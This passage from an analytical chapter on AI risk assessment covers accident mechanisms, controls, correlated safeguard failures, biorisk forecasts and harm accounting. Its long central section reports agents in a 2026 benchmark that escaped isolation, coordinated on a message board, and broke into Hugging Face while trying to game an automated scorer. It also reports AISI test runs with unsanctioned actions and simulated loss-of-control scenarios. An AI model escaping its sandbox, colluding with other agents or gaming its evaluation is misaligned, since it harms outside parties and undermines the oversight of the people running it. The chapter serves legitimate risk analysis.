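The attackers described so far all want to harm someone, or want something they can get only by harming someone. Murray's list of actors also allows for accidents. In an ordinary accident, people use an AI system for a legitimate purpose and it hurts somebody anyway. By the summer of 2026, analysts also had to consider AI agents that started a harmful chain of events themselves while working on a task that didn't call for it.

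### How accidents happen

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET study, identifies six mechanisms of harm. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 reports of harm and near misses. Three of the mechanisms involve intent: someone builds a system to do harm, misuses a system built for something else, or attacks a system to make it misbehave. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm.

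In an AI failure, the system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased results. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the calculation wrong for more than 19 per cent of participants. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

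Oversight fails when the person who should catch a system's mistakes does not. American investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system returned control less than a second before impact, so the driver, though formally in charge, had no time to act.

Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended in a setting it does not suit. In Chicago, a gunshot detector led the police to send officers out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before. Officers then took longer to reach emergency callers and were less likely to arrest anyone. A test of the detector's accuracy would not have revealed these effects.

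Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents from a database and found that AI failure played a part in 89, more than any other mechanism. The database relies on press reports, which favour striking stories over the slow effects of a badly placed system, so these figures are a weaker guide to incidents in the world than to those in the database. Hoffmann also acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. She treated borderline cases as unintentional unless she had evidence otherwise, which is reasonable but raises the count of accidents.

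### An accident in six parts

In one of Hoffmann's cases, immigrants to the United Kingdom could take a test to prove their competence in English. The testing organisation, ETS, used voice-recognition software to find people who had sat the test for several candidates. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. ETS staff declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on their findings.

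The software was a hazard of incompetence in Chin's sense because it could not perform its task. ETS started the chain of harm by using the software, and the government continued it by acting on the results, but neither was a threat actor. In an accident, the "actor" is whoever deploys the system and anyone who relies on its output.

Both organisations wanted to catch cheats, but that aim doesn't explain why they accepted such implausible results. Hoffmann suggests the reviewers trusted the software too readily and used its results as a starting point for their own judgement. These are habits of mind more than incentives. Incentives matter more in another of her cases, NarxCare, a program that scores American patients' risk of opioid misuse. Doctors who fear losing their licences if they seem to overprescribe follow the scores closely, even when a patient has a legitimate need for the drug.

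The resources were the recordings, the reviewers' time and, above all, the state's power to cancel a visa. Without that power, the software would have harmed nobody. As a control, two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a test invalid. But 97 per cent of candidates were flagged, so a flag was almost no evidence of cheating. If 10 per cent of candidates had cheated and the software caught them all, a flag would raise the probability that a given candidate had cheated only from 10 to 10.3 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.97). Anyone who looked at the totals could have seen this, but apparently nobody did. The people harmed were the candidates who lost their visas.

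An estimate of accidental harm also replaces the number of attackers and their attempts with the number of times people use the system. Suppose 10,000 honest candidates take the test, the software flags 97 per cent of them, and reviewers wrongly confirm half the flags. About 4,850 honest people would then lose their results.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark mentioned earlier. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but some of them got online, shared their findings on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*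 (2026), produced with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators.

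The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal solutions. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but agrees that many agents kept going for days after they had an answer because they were worried about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were worried about, so none of this could have improved their scores.

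The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They had earlier taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing provider. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

The outside investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators relied heavily on AI models to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they say these models are often unreliable. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong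 blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the access that American transport-accident investigators get. The limits affect conclusions about why the agents acted as they did more than the count of agents, which can be checked against the message board.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month, in the tests mentioned earlier that gave its agents open internet access. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards switched off, took the other two. In its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI says that the attempts failed, that it knows of no real-world harm, and that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples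 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation announced similar findings on the same day.

### Translating the parts

Murray's parts need new meanings when the agent itself starts the chain of events.

| Part | Human attacker | AI agent acting unasked | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What the model helps a person do | What the model can do by itself | Finding and exploiting flaws unaided |
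| Actors | People or groups | Running copies | Tens of thousands launched, about 700 involved |
| Incentives | Expected gains and losses | Propensity, and what training rewarded | Cheating, and persistence on impossible tasks |
| Resources | Skill, time, money, access | Permissions, computing power, tools | Large computing budgets, and more access than OpenAI had granted |
| Controls | Refusals, defences, police | Isolation, monitoring, a safe way to give up | Isolation that failed, and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
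| Harm recipients | Chosen victims | Anyone whose systems seem useful for the task | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, OpenAI |

Some evidence suggests that training rewards can take the place of incentives in a scenario like this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that attempts to probe beyond the permitted limits had become more common, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI claims only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

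The comparison has other limits. The earlier rule for a gang compares the gain from an attack with its downsides. An analyst who applied it to the true rewards in July would have predicted no attack, because the agents had nothing to gain. The analyst would have needed to consider what the agents mistakenly thought the scorer rewarded, or the habits they had learned in training. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain by individual reward.

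Propensity also explains less than an incentive does. A high propensity to break in means only that a model often does so, whereas knowing that a gang wants ransoms helps predict what it will do in a new situation. How often a model breaks in also depends heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

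For AI agents, computing power corresponds fairly well to labour. The agents behind most of the incident used very large amounts of reasoning, and some turned to riskier strategies as they used more. OpenAI paid for this computing power, whereas a gang would have to pay for its own labour. Permissions fit less well as a resource, because the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. An analyst should record what an agent is allowed to use and, separately, what it could reach if its isolation failed.

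Counting copies is the least reliable part of the translation. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an unsanctioned attack. If they are isolated, the expected number involved is one. If they can communicate, and the first to start draws in 90 per cent of the rest, the expected number is about 570, although no copy has become more likely to start. Something like this happened in July. METR found that 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Yet there was one breach of Hugging Face, not 700. The number of copies is a fair measure of the opportunities for an incident to start, but it doesn't reliably predict how many separate incidents to expect.

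### Did the agents have goals?

The argument for describing the agents as having goals is that it explains what they did. They divided up the work, gave one another assignments and collected access that might be useful later. They already had their answers when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack looks pointless unless they were trying to get those answers past the scorer. According to METR, they also recognised that the attack was outside their task. Most joined anyway, though a few refused on ethical grounds.

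On the other reading, the same events were a series of engineering failures. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had no safe way to give up. OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning in many other settings but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasise these missed warnings. This reading has the advantage of identifying people who could have acted differently. Fortune (2026)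 quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

An AI that bears no malice can still have goals, though, just as a burglar who breaks a window to get the silver has a goal other than breaking the window. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term falls between the two readings and suggests the genie of folklore who grants a wish in a way the wisher never meant. A risk analyst doesn't have to decide whether an agent has goals in the full human sense. Chin argues that even in the extreme case, in which a highly capable AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, the AI needs only the competence to make and carry out plans, whether or not it acts with intent.

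The difference matters in practice when someone closes a route. Suppose there are four routes out of a test environment, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working. If a fault can send an agent down only the first route, closing it reduces the chance of escape from 50 per cent to zero. If the agent tries each route until one works, closing the first reduces the chance only from about 94 to 88 per cent. The dispute over terrorists and earthquakes raises the same issue, with a terrorist instead of software.

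Events in July favour the second model. OpenAI repaired the affected service after an outage early in the month, which also erased the agents' first message board. By 8 July, agents in a new round of tests had found other ways to communicate and get online. They were fresh copies working on new tasks, so they were not continuing an earlier plan. The AI model itself tended to look for workarounds. Even an analyst who regards the whole episode as bad engineering would therefore be wrong to estimate the remaining risk by subtracting each repaired flaw. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the fit between what a model does and what its developers intend) as of security.

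### What to compare the risk with

For misuse, analysts estimate the risk with AI and subtract the risk without it. The same calculation works for many accidents. For example, it would be useful to know how many honest candidates ETS would have accused if people had compared the voices without software.

Subtracting a baseline risk makes little sense when an AI agent starts the chain itself, because without the AI there is no actor. The baseline is then zero by definition, so the marginal risk is the whole risk. Human hackers could also have broken into Hugging Face, and the company needs to consider them when it plans its defences. But their attacks belong to other scenarios, and subtracting the risk they pose would not show how much danger OpenAI's tests had created.

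Comparisons that keep the AI and change something else are more useful. A developer can compare a new model with the previous one, or the same model with and without a safeguard, as OpenAI did when it found the 100-fold difference. To estimate how many incidents would remain, the developer also needs to know the starting rate. If agents compromised infrastructure in half of all runs under the July conditions, a 100-fold reduction would leave one run in 200. For a company that starts tens of thousands of runs, that could still mean hundreds of incidents.

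The standard methods were not designed for harm that no person intends. Jackson and colleagues observe that existing cyber risk frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and do not treat AI systems as threat actors in their own right. Their own research agenda covers only some forms of loss of control. Chin maps routes to loss of control but does not assign them probabilities.

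### Attempts to estimate loss of control

Researchers published several attempts at measurement in 2026. AISI's count gives a rough rate of unsanctioned action, about 8 per cent of runs. This is an average over several models, and one model took nearly all the actions, so it is not the rate for any particular model. It also counts attempts, and none of the 19 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, and the next targets might have weaker defences.

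*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a score that would predict loss of control before it happens. Since nobody can safely let the real thing occur in order to check, the researchers test the score against simulated failures in contained environments. The simulations cover four dangers:

- an AI system that develops its own capabilities beyond authorised limits
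- one that undermines other agents to gain an advantage
- one that pursues a hidden objective while appearing to comply
- several that cooperate to get round restrictions

The Hugging Face breach resembles the last of these, so the choice of scenarios seems sensible. But a score that predicts failures in a simulation may not predict them in ordinary use. That depends on how closely the simulation resembles ordinary use, and the propensity of OpenAI's models changed 100-fold with their surroundings.

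*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty with the rate researchers usually report, which is how often an agent goes out of bounds within a fixed number of steps. This rate depends on both how persistently the agent tries and how easily the boundary gives way, so it is not the chance of harm per attempt. The two causes need different remedies.

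The idea of competing hazards is that a run can end in more than one way, so an agent that stops safely has no further chance to do harm. Let *h* be the chance at each step that the agent goes out of bounds, and *s* the chance that it stops safely. The probability that it has gone out of bounds within *n* steps is

P = h/(h + s) × [1 − (1 − h − s)ⁿ].

The table applies this formula to two invented agents. Both have a 0.1 per cent chance of going out of bounds at each step. One also has a 0.9 per cent chance of giving up at each step, while the other never gives up.

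| Steps allowed | Agent that sometimes gives up | Agent that never gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |

A test that ended after ten steps would show no difference between the two agents. After 1,000 steps, the persistent agent is six times as likely as the other to have gone out of bounds. The agents in the July breach rarely gave up, and some worked for days, so short tests could have seriously understated the danger. To estimate the risk in use, an analyst would need the number of runs, the damage when a run goes wrong, and the values of *h* and *s* for the setting in which the agents will run. The formula would still treat each run as separate, although the agents in July did not work separately.

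## What do controls change, and how is their effect estimated?

A control is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe. For example, giving an agent a safe way to give up makes it less likely to do harm. Different controls change different parts of a scenario.

Some controls act on the hazard by removing a capability. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. Others reduce the number of actors by restricting access, as when a company vets customers, bans accounts or keeps a model's weights private. Still others make an attack take more effort. If every supplier checks its customers, a would-be attacker has to take time to prepare a cover story and may decide not to try.

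Detecting attempts gives defenders a chance to interrupt them. But monitoring depends on alarms leading to a timely response, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out. A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the company's agents still broke into Hugging Face in July. A firm that might be attacked can also protect itself by updating its software, and can limit or repair the damage by keeping backups.

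Guide 51 ranks safe design as the most dependable control, followed by guards and protective devices, then instructions to the user. It uses this order because a product's own features tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. Removing a capability from a model comes closest to safe design, but Ziosi and colleagues report uneven results. Filtering the training data may leave a model without complex scientific knowledge, but it seems not to remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Skills with ordinary uses are also hard to remove, since writing code to break into a computer system has a lot in common with writing any other code.

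### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram arranges controls around a single undesired event. In Koessler and Schuett's description, the analyst puts the event in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and mitigating controls go between the event and the consequences. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, preventive controls mainly lower the probability *p*, and mitigating controls lower the damage *x*.

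The table gives a bow-tie for the biological and extortion scenarios, with the left side of the diagram at the top.

| | Biological attack | Extortion of a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | A group gets expert help from a model, supplies and laboratory skill | A gang uses a model to deceive an employee and enter the network |
| Preventive controls | Filtered training data, refusals by the model, checks on customers and orders, intelligence work | Refusals by the model, account bans, mail filters, software updates |
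| Central event | The group releases a pathogen | The gang locks the firm's files |
| Mitigating controls | Disease surveillance, isolation of cases, vaccines, treatment | Backups, a recovery plan |
| Consequences | Illness and death, overwhelmed hospitals, economic loss | Lost business, a ransom, exposed customer data |

A control's place depends on when it takes effect. The firm makes its backups before the attack, but they reduce the harm only afterwards. The place also depends on which event the analyst puts at the centre. If that event were the first infection instead of the release, a vaccine that people had already received would move to the preventive side. A control may also address only some of the consequences. A backup restores the firm's files but does nothing about customer data that the gang has copied.

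More detailed bow-ties include "escalation factors", which are conditions that could make a control fail. They are worth adding because without them a weak control can look as good as a strong one. For example, Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie in which the central event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Its mitigating controls include human oversight. An analyst who looked for escalation factors would see that the central event itself could make that oversight fail.

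Koessler and Schuett recommend the method because it is simple and focuses on controls. They also warn that it assumes a linear chain and ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls, so it suits the extortion of a firm better than a race between developers.

In the earlier ransomware calculation, ten groups caused about $102 million of harm a year. If better mail filters halved an attack's chance of success, and better backups cut the damage per successful attack by a quarter, the residual risk (what is left after the controls) would be about $38 million. This assumes that attacks that get past the filter are no more damaging than the ones it stops. The assumption may not hold, because a gang skilled enough to get past the filter may also be skilled enough to find and destroy the backups.

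### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

AI companies often rely on several layers of control, an approach known as defence in depth. Suppose a model's refusals, a filter on its answers and a monitor on users' accounts each stop 90 per cent of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 0.1 per cent of attempts get through. Now suppose that one shared weakness defeats all three 5 per cent of the time. The share that gets through becomes

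0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051.

If 5 per cent of attempts exploit a weakness shared by every layer, about 5.1 per cent of all attempts get through, roughly 51 times as many as without that weakness. Strengthening the separate layers would hardly help, because about 5 per cent would still get through even if each layer stopped 99 per cent of the other attempts. Halving the share of attempts that exploit the weakness would reduce the total to about 2.6 per cent.

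Testing one layer at a time would show that each layer in this example fails 14.5 per cent of the time in total, but not that the failures coincide. To detect that, a tester has to attack the whole system, or at least record which attempts defeat which layers.

Nuclear engineers have studied such failures for decades. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear plants, a common-cause failure combines a cause with a "coupling factor" that exposes several components to that cause. For an AI company, the cause might be an unusual kind of request, and the coupling factor might be that the refusals, filter and monitor all depend on similar models.

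Engineers often express the dependence as a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from events that disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, three layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time would together let through about 0.6 per cent of attempts, six times as many as if the layers failed independently. In the example with the shared weakness, the beta factor is about a third.

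AI safeguards could well be at the bad end of this range. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test the same software, cites research in which different models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore get less protection than it expects, and the shortfall may grow as both models improve.

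Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended share weaknesses. They checked each technique against seven conditions under which it might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or developers' unwillingness to accept a safer but less useful system. They tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared, though the techniques vary. Their analysis was theoretical, so it gives reasons to expect correlated failures but doesn't measure how often they occur.

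Dung and Mai point out that a less reliable control can add more protection if it fails under different conditions from those already in place. Suppose an existing filter lets through 10 per cent of attempts. If a second filter lets through only 5 per cent, but all of those also get past the first, then 5 per cent get past both. A cruder check that lets through 20 per cent but fails independently of the first filter would reduce the total to 2 per cent. In the biological case, checks by a laboratory supplier have this advantage, because a request that gets past a language model won't necessarily get past a company that checks who its customers are.

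Attackers make the dependence worse because they look for shared weaknesses and keep using any they find. If 5 per cent of possible requests defeat all three layers, an attacker who knows which ones they are will succeed nearly every time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for governments, recommends defence in depth but warns that such methods are unlikely to be enough alone, partly because they focus on accidents and malfunctions.

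### What experts think safeguards would do to biological risk

Researchers have asked people to forecast whether safeguards would prevent epidemics, because nobody can test this by experiment. The largest such study is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its panel of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They did this first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

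The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
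| The same ability among non-experts, with the safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, governments would require the most advanced models to have closed weights, companies would protect them against jailbreaks (requests that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and major economies would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The package lowers the median risk estimate from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent. On these medians, it removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. The 1.5 per cent estimate is based on a different assumption about AI.

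This is decent evidence that specialists think safeguards matter and don't regard the extra risk as unavoidable. It is much weaker evidence of how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The panel was answering hypothetical questions, and it is a very strong assumption that half of non-experts could synthesise a virus. In the later laboratory trial, only about 5 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks. Because the panel assessed the three measures together, the 0.4 per cent figure also doesn't show which of them a government should adopt first.

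Waiting will not settle the matter either. The probability of 2028 passing without such an epidemic is 99.7 per cent at the baseline and 98.75 per cent under the more dangerous assumption, so that outcome would hardly favour one over the other. Anyone checking the forecasters has to look at their other predictions, which varied in accuracy. Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

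The forecasters in FRI's later survey instead overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked them about the risk of a similar event, a human-caused outbreak resulting in at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The middle half of the first-round forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold spread that is far larger than the roughly threefold effect of the safeguards in the earlier study. The survey also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, and a model's refusals would do little to prevent many of those.

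### How safeguards have performed

Direct tests of safeguards are less speculative than forecasts, though they measure only one step of a scenario. In a February 2026 review of the evidence, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced models remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. These attacks show that the safeguards can fail, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts.

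They similarly find that unlearning suppresses harmful abilities in most situations, but that determined users can restore them. They also report that red-teaming regularly misses failures that appear after release. A developer who took either as proof of safety could therefore release a model that is protected mainly against people who aren't trying very hard. That protection still has some value, since many people who might misuse a model are not very persistent.

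Test results usually describe single attempts, but the chance of getting through rises with repeated attempts. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts against a safeguard that stops 99 per cent of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, even though the safeguard still stops the same share of attempts. The gain disappears if the person can easily open new accounts. The activist who attacked 42 organisations used access keys stolen from real customers, which would have weakened this kind of control.

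### What open weights remove and what they leave

Account bans work only if the company runs the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up bans, along with monitoring, the power to withdraw the model and the ability to repair mistakes. According to a presentation published by the California State Assembly, developers have repeatedly patched closed models after testers found them disclosing dangerous material, but they can't do the same for open-weight models.

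A control on the training data is more likely to survive when users can modify the model. If the model never learned something, users can't get it by removing refusals, though they could try to teach the model the missing material. Controls outside the model also remain. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that every seller of synthetic genetic material screen its orders, verify its customers and report those who fail the checks. This screening works the same way whether or not a customer has used a model. Hospitals can also still treat patients, and firms can still restore their files. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) says that how well a safeguard works may depend on how the developer makes the model available.

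Open models can also make the safeguards on closed models less effective, because actors can switch. Suppose a closed model's safeguards prevent 90 per cent of harmful uses. If 40 per cent of the actors move to an equally capable open model without safeguards, 46 per cent of the harmful uses remain (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) instead of 10 per cent. This is why the closed-weights requirement in the FRI package is important. The forecast of 0.4 per cent does not apply if anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

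### Who has to show that the controls are enough?

If a developer tests a safeguard 100 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real attacks. The 100 tests may be enough to justify a release if critics have to prove that the safeguard is inadequate, but they are far too few if the developer has to prove that it is adequate.

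The EU's Code of Practice leans towards making developers show that the risk is acceptable. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers must set criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, tests failed to bring out its full abilities, or users get round the safeguards. Their report on the model must also give their reasons for going ahead. If the risk is unacceptable, they should add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

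Company practice falls short of this. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out the safety margin, and that they apply capability thresholds in different ways, which makes their decisions hard for outsiders to compare. A single figure, such as the 91.5 per cent refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra in 2026, establishes little on its own. An outsider would also need to know how useful the other 8.5 per cent of answers were to an attacker, and whether another layer of controls would have stopped them.

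The case for putting the burden on developers is strong because they know their models best, control access to them and profit from their release. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to show that their products stay within a regulator's limits. But safety cases, the usual way to do this, have the gaps discussed earlier. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases suit mature technologies better than ones with many poorly understood risks, and may create a false sense of safety.

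A developer that has to prove its own product safe has an interest in finding it safe. Touzet and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. The Belfer Center proposes that governments license private auditors to enforce biological safeguards. Either arrangement would be better than developers judging themselves, provided that the auditors can see enough of the system and don't depend on the developer for future contracts.

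### Resilience when scenarios run out

All of this assumes that someone can describe the scenario well enough to design a control for it. In the essay on the shifting nature of AI risk, Murray argues for resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, once analysts can no longer work through the scenarios. A preventive control usually has to fit a particular route to harm, but a hospital with spare beds or a firm with good backups can recover from many kinds of attack, including some that nobody predicted.

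Analysts can underestimate how severe an accident could be, even in a machine that people designed. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes an accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in September 2008, when an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was substantially greater than in the worst credible accident of an earlier risk analysis. Engineers afterwards revised the analysis and improved the protection, which is an argument against giving up on scenarios.

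How much to spend on resilience depends largely on how many of the routes to harm are known to analysts. Suppose there are ten routes, each with an expected loss of $10 million a year, and that prevention removes 90 per cent of the risk on the known routes, while resilience halves the damage on all ten.

| Routes that analysts have found | Loss with prevention only | Loss with resilience only | Loss with both |
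|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | $28 million | $50 million | $14 million |
| 3 of 10 | $73 million | $50 million | $36.5 million |

Prevention works better than resilience when analysts know most of the routes to harm, and worse when they know few. Analysts can't count the routes they have missed, so they can't be certain which case applies.

The main objection is that resilience may weaken prevention. If a developer becomes less careful because it expects society to cope, and the chance of harm on every route doubles, the expected loss with resilience alone returns to $100 million, so the spending has not reduced it. Developers also have a reason to prefer resilience even where prevention would be cheaper overall, because they pay for most of the safeguards on their models, while hospitals, firms and taxpayers pay for recovery. The terrorism insurance mentioned earlier raises the same worry.

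Some losses also can't be reversed. A firm can restore its files, but a health service can't bring back people who died before treatment reached them. Resilience to such harms has to mean limiting the damage quickly, and this may be largely impossible if an epidemic spreads faster than hospitals can respond. The argument for resilience is therefore much stronger for extortion than for a pandemic, although analysts have the fewest past attacks to learn from when studying pandemics.

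## Who and what is harmed, and how is the harm counted?

How much to spend on prevention or recovery depends on whose losses count. Murray lists people, economic assets and democratic institutions as recipients of harm. Most of the figures so far have been in deaths or dollars, which are the easiest to count. In its framework for describing harm from AI, CSET asks investigators to identify the affected entity, the AI system, the harm, and the link between the system and the harm. The entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place or the natural environment, and one event often harms several.

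### People

Even a death toll depends on whether the analyst includes indirect deaths, such as those in an epidemic that happen because the hospitals are full. Injuries are harder still, since a total number of injured people gives a broken wrist the same weight as lifelong paralysis. Health economists often use the disability-adjusted life year, which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a condition, after multiplying the latter by a weight for how bad the condition is. If ten people each lose 30 years of life and 100 people each live for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.3, each group loses 300 disability-adjusted life years. The weights are judgements that people can reasonably dispute.

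Psychological harm is easy to leave out of a count because outsiders often can't see it. Someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image may lose no money and need no hospital treatment. An investigator can measure the harm with questionnaires, diagnoses or days off work, but diagnoses and days off miss people who suffer without seeking help or taking time off.

Totals also hide how harm is spread. CSET describes a system that the Dutch tax authority used to detect welfare fraud. The system wrongly flagged thousands of families for cheating on childcare benefits, and the authority stopped their payments, driving many into debt. The system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so it disproportionately flagged immigrants. The total value of the lost benefits would not show that the families depended on them, or that some groups were much more likely to be flagged.

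Averages can also hide a higher risk to one group. CSET cites a study in which an AI trained on common sets of X-ray images under-diagnosed some groups of patients. Suppose such a system misses 1 per cent of cases among 90,000 patients from one group and 5 per cent among 10,000 from another. It misses 1.4 per cent overall, which might look acceptable to a hospital, although patients in the smaller group face five times the risk of a missed diagnosis.

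### Economic assets

A firm's losses from an attack include what the attackers take, lost business and the cost of recovery. Suppose a gang locks a firm's files for a week. The firm pays a $100,000 ransom, loses $300,000 in profit and spends $200,000 on restoring its systems, so the attack costs it $600,000. If its customers go to rivals, who make an extra $200,000 in profit, the cost to legitimate businesses as a whole is $400,000. Which figure is right depends on whether the question is about the firm or the economy.

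If an insurer covers $400,000 of the firm's $600,000 loss, the insurer bears that part first, and other firms may eventually bear it through higher premiums. The total loss is still $600,000, so adding the insurer's payment to it would count $400,000 twice. The firm may also pass on some of its costs through higher prices or lower wages. Other losses never appear in its accounts, such as the time its customers spend dealing with stolen personal data.

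The harm from some frauds is easy to count. In a 2019 case that CSET mentions, criminals used a deepfake to steal €220,000 from a British firm, so there was one victim and a known sum. The harm from a week without a hospital's computers goes far beyond the repair bill, and part of it falls on patients, so it should also be counted as harm to people.

### Democratic institutions

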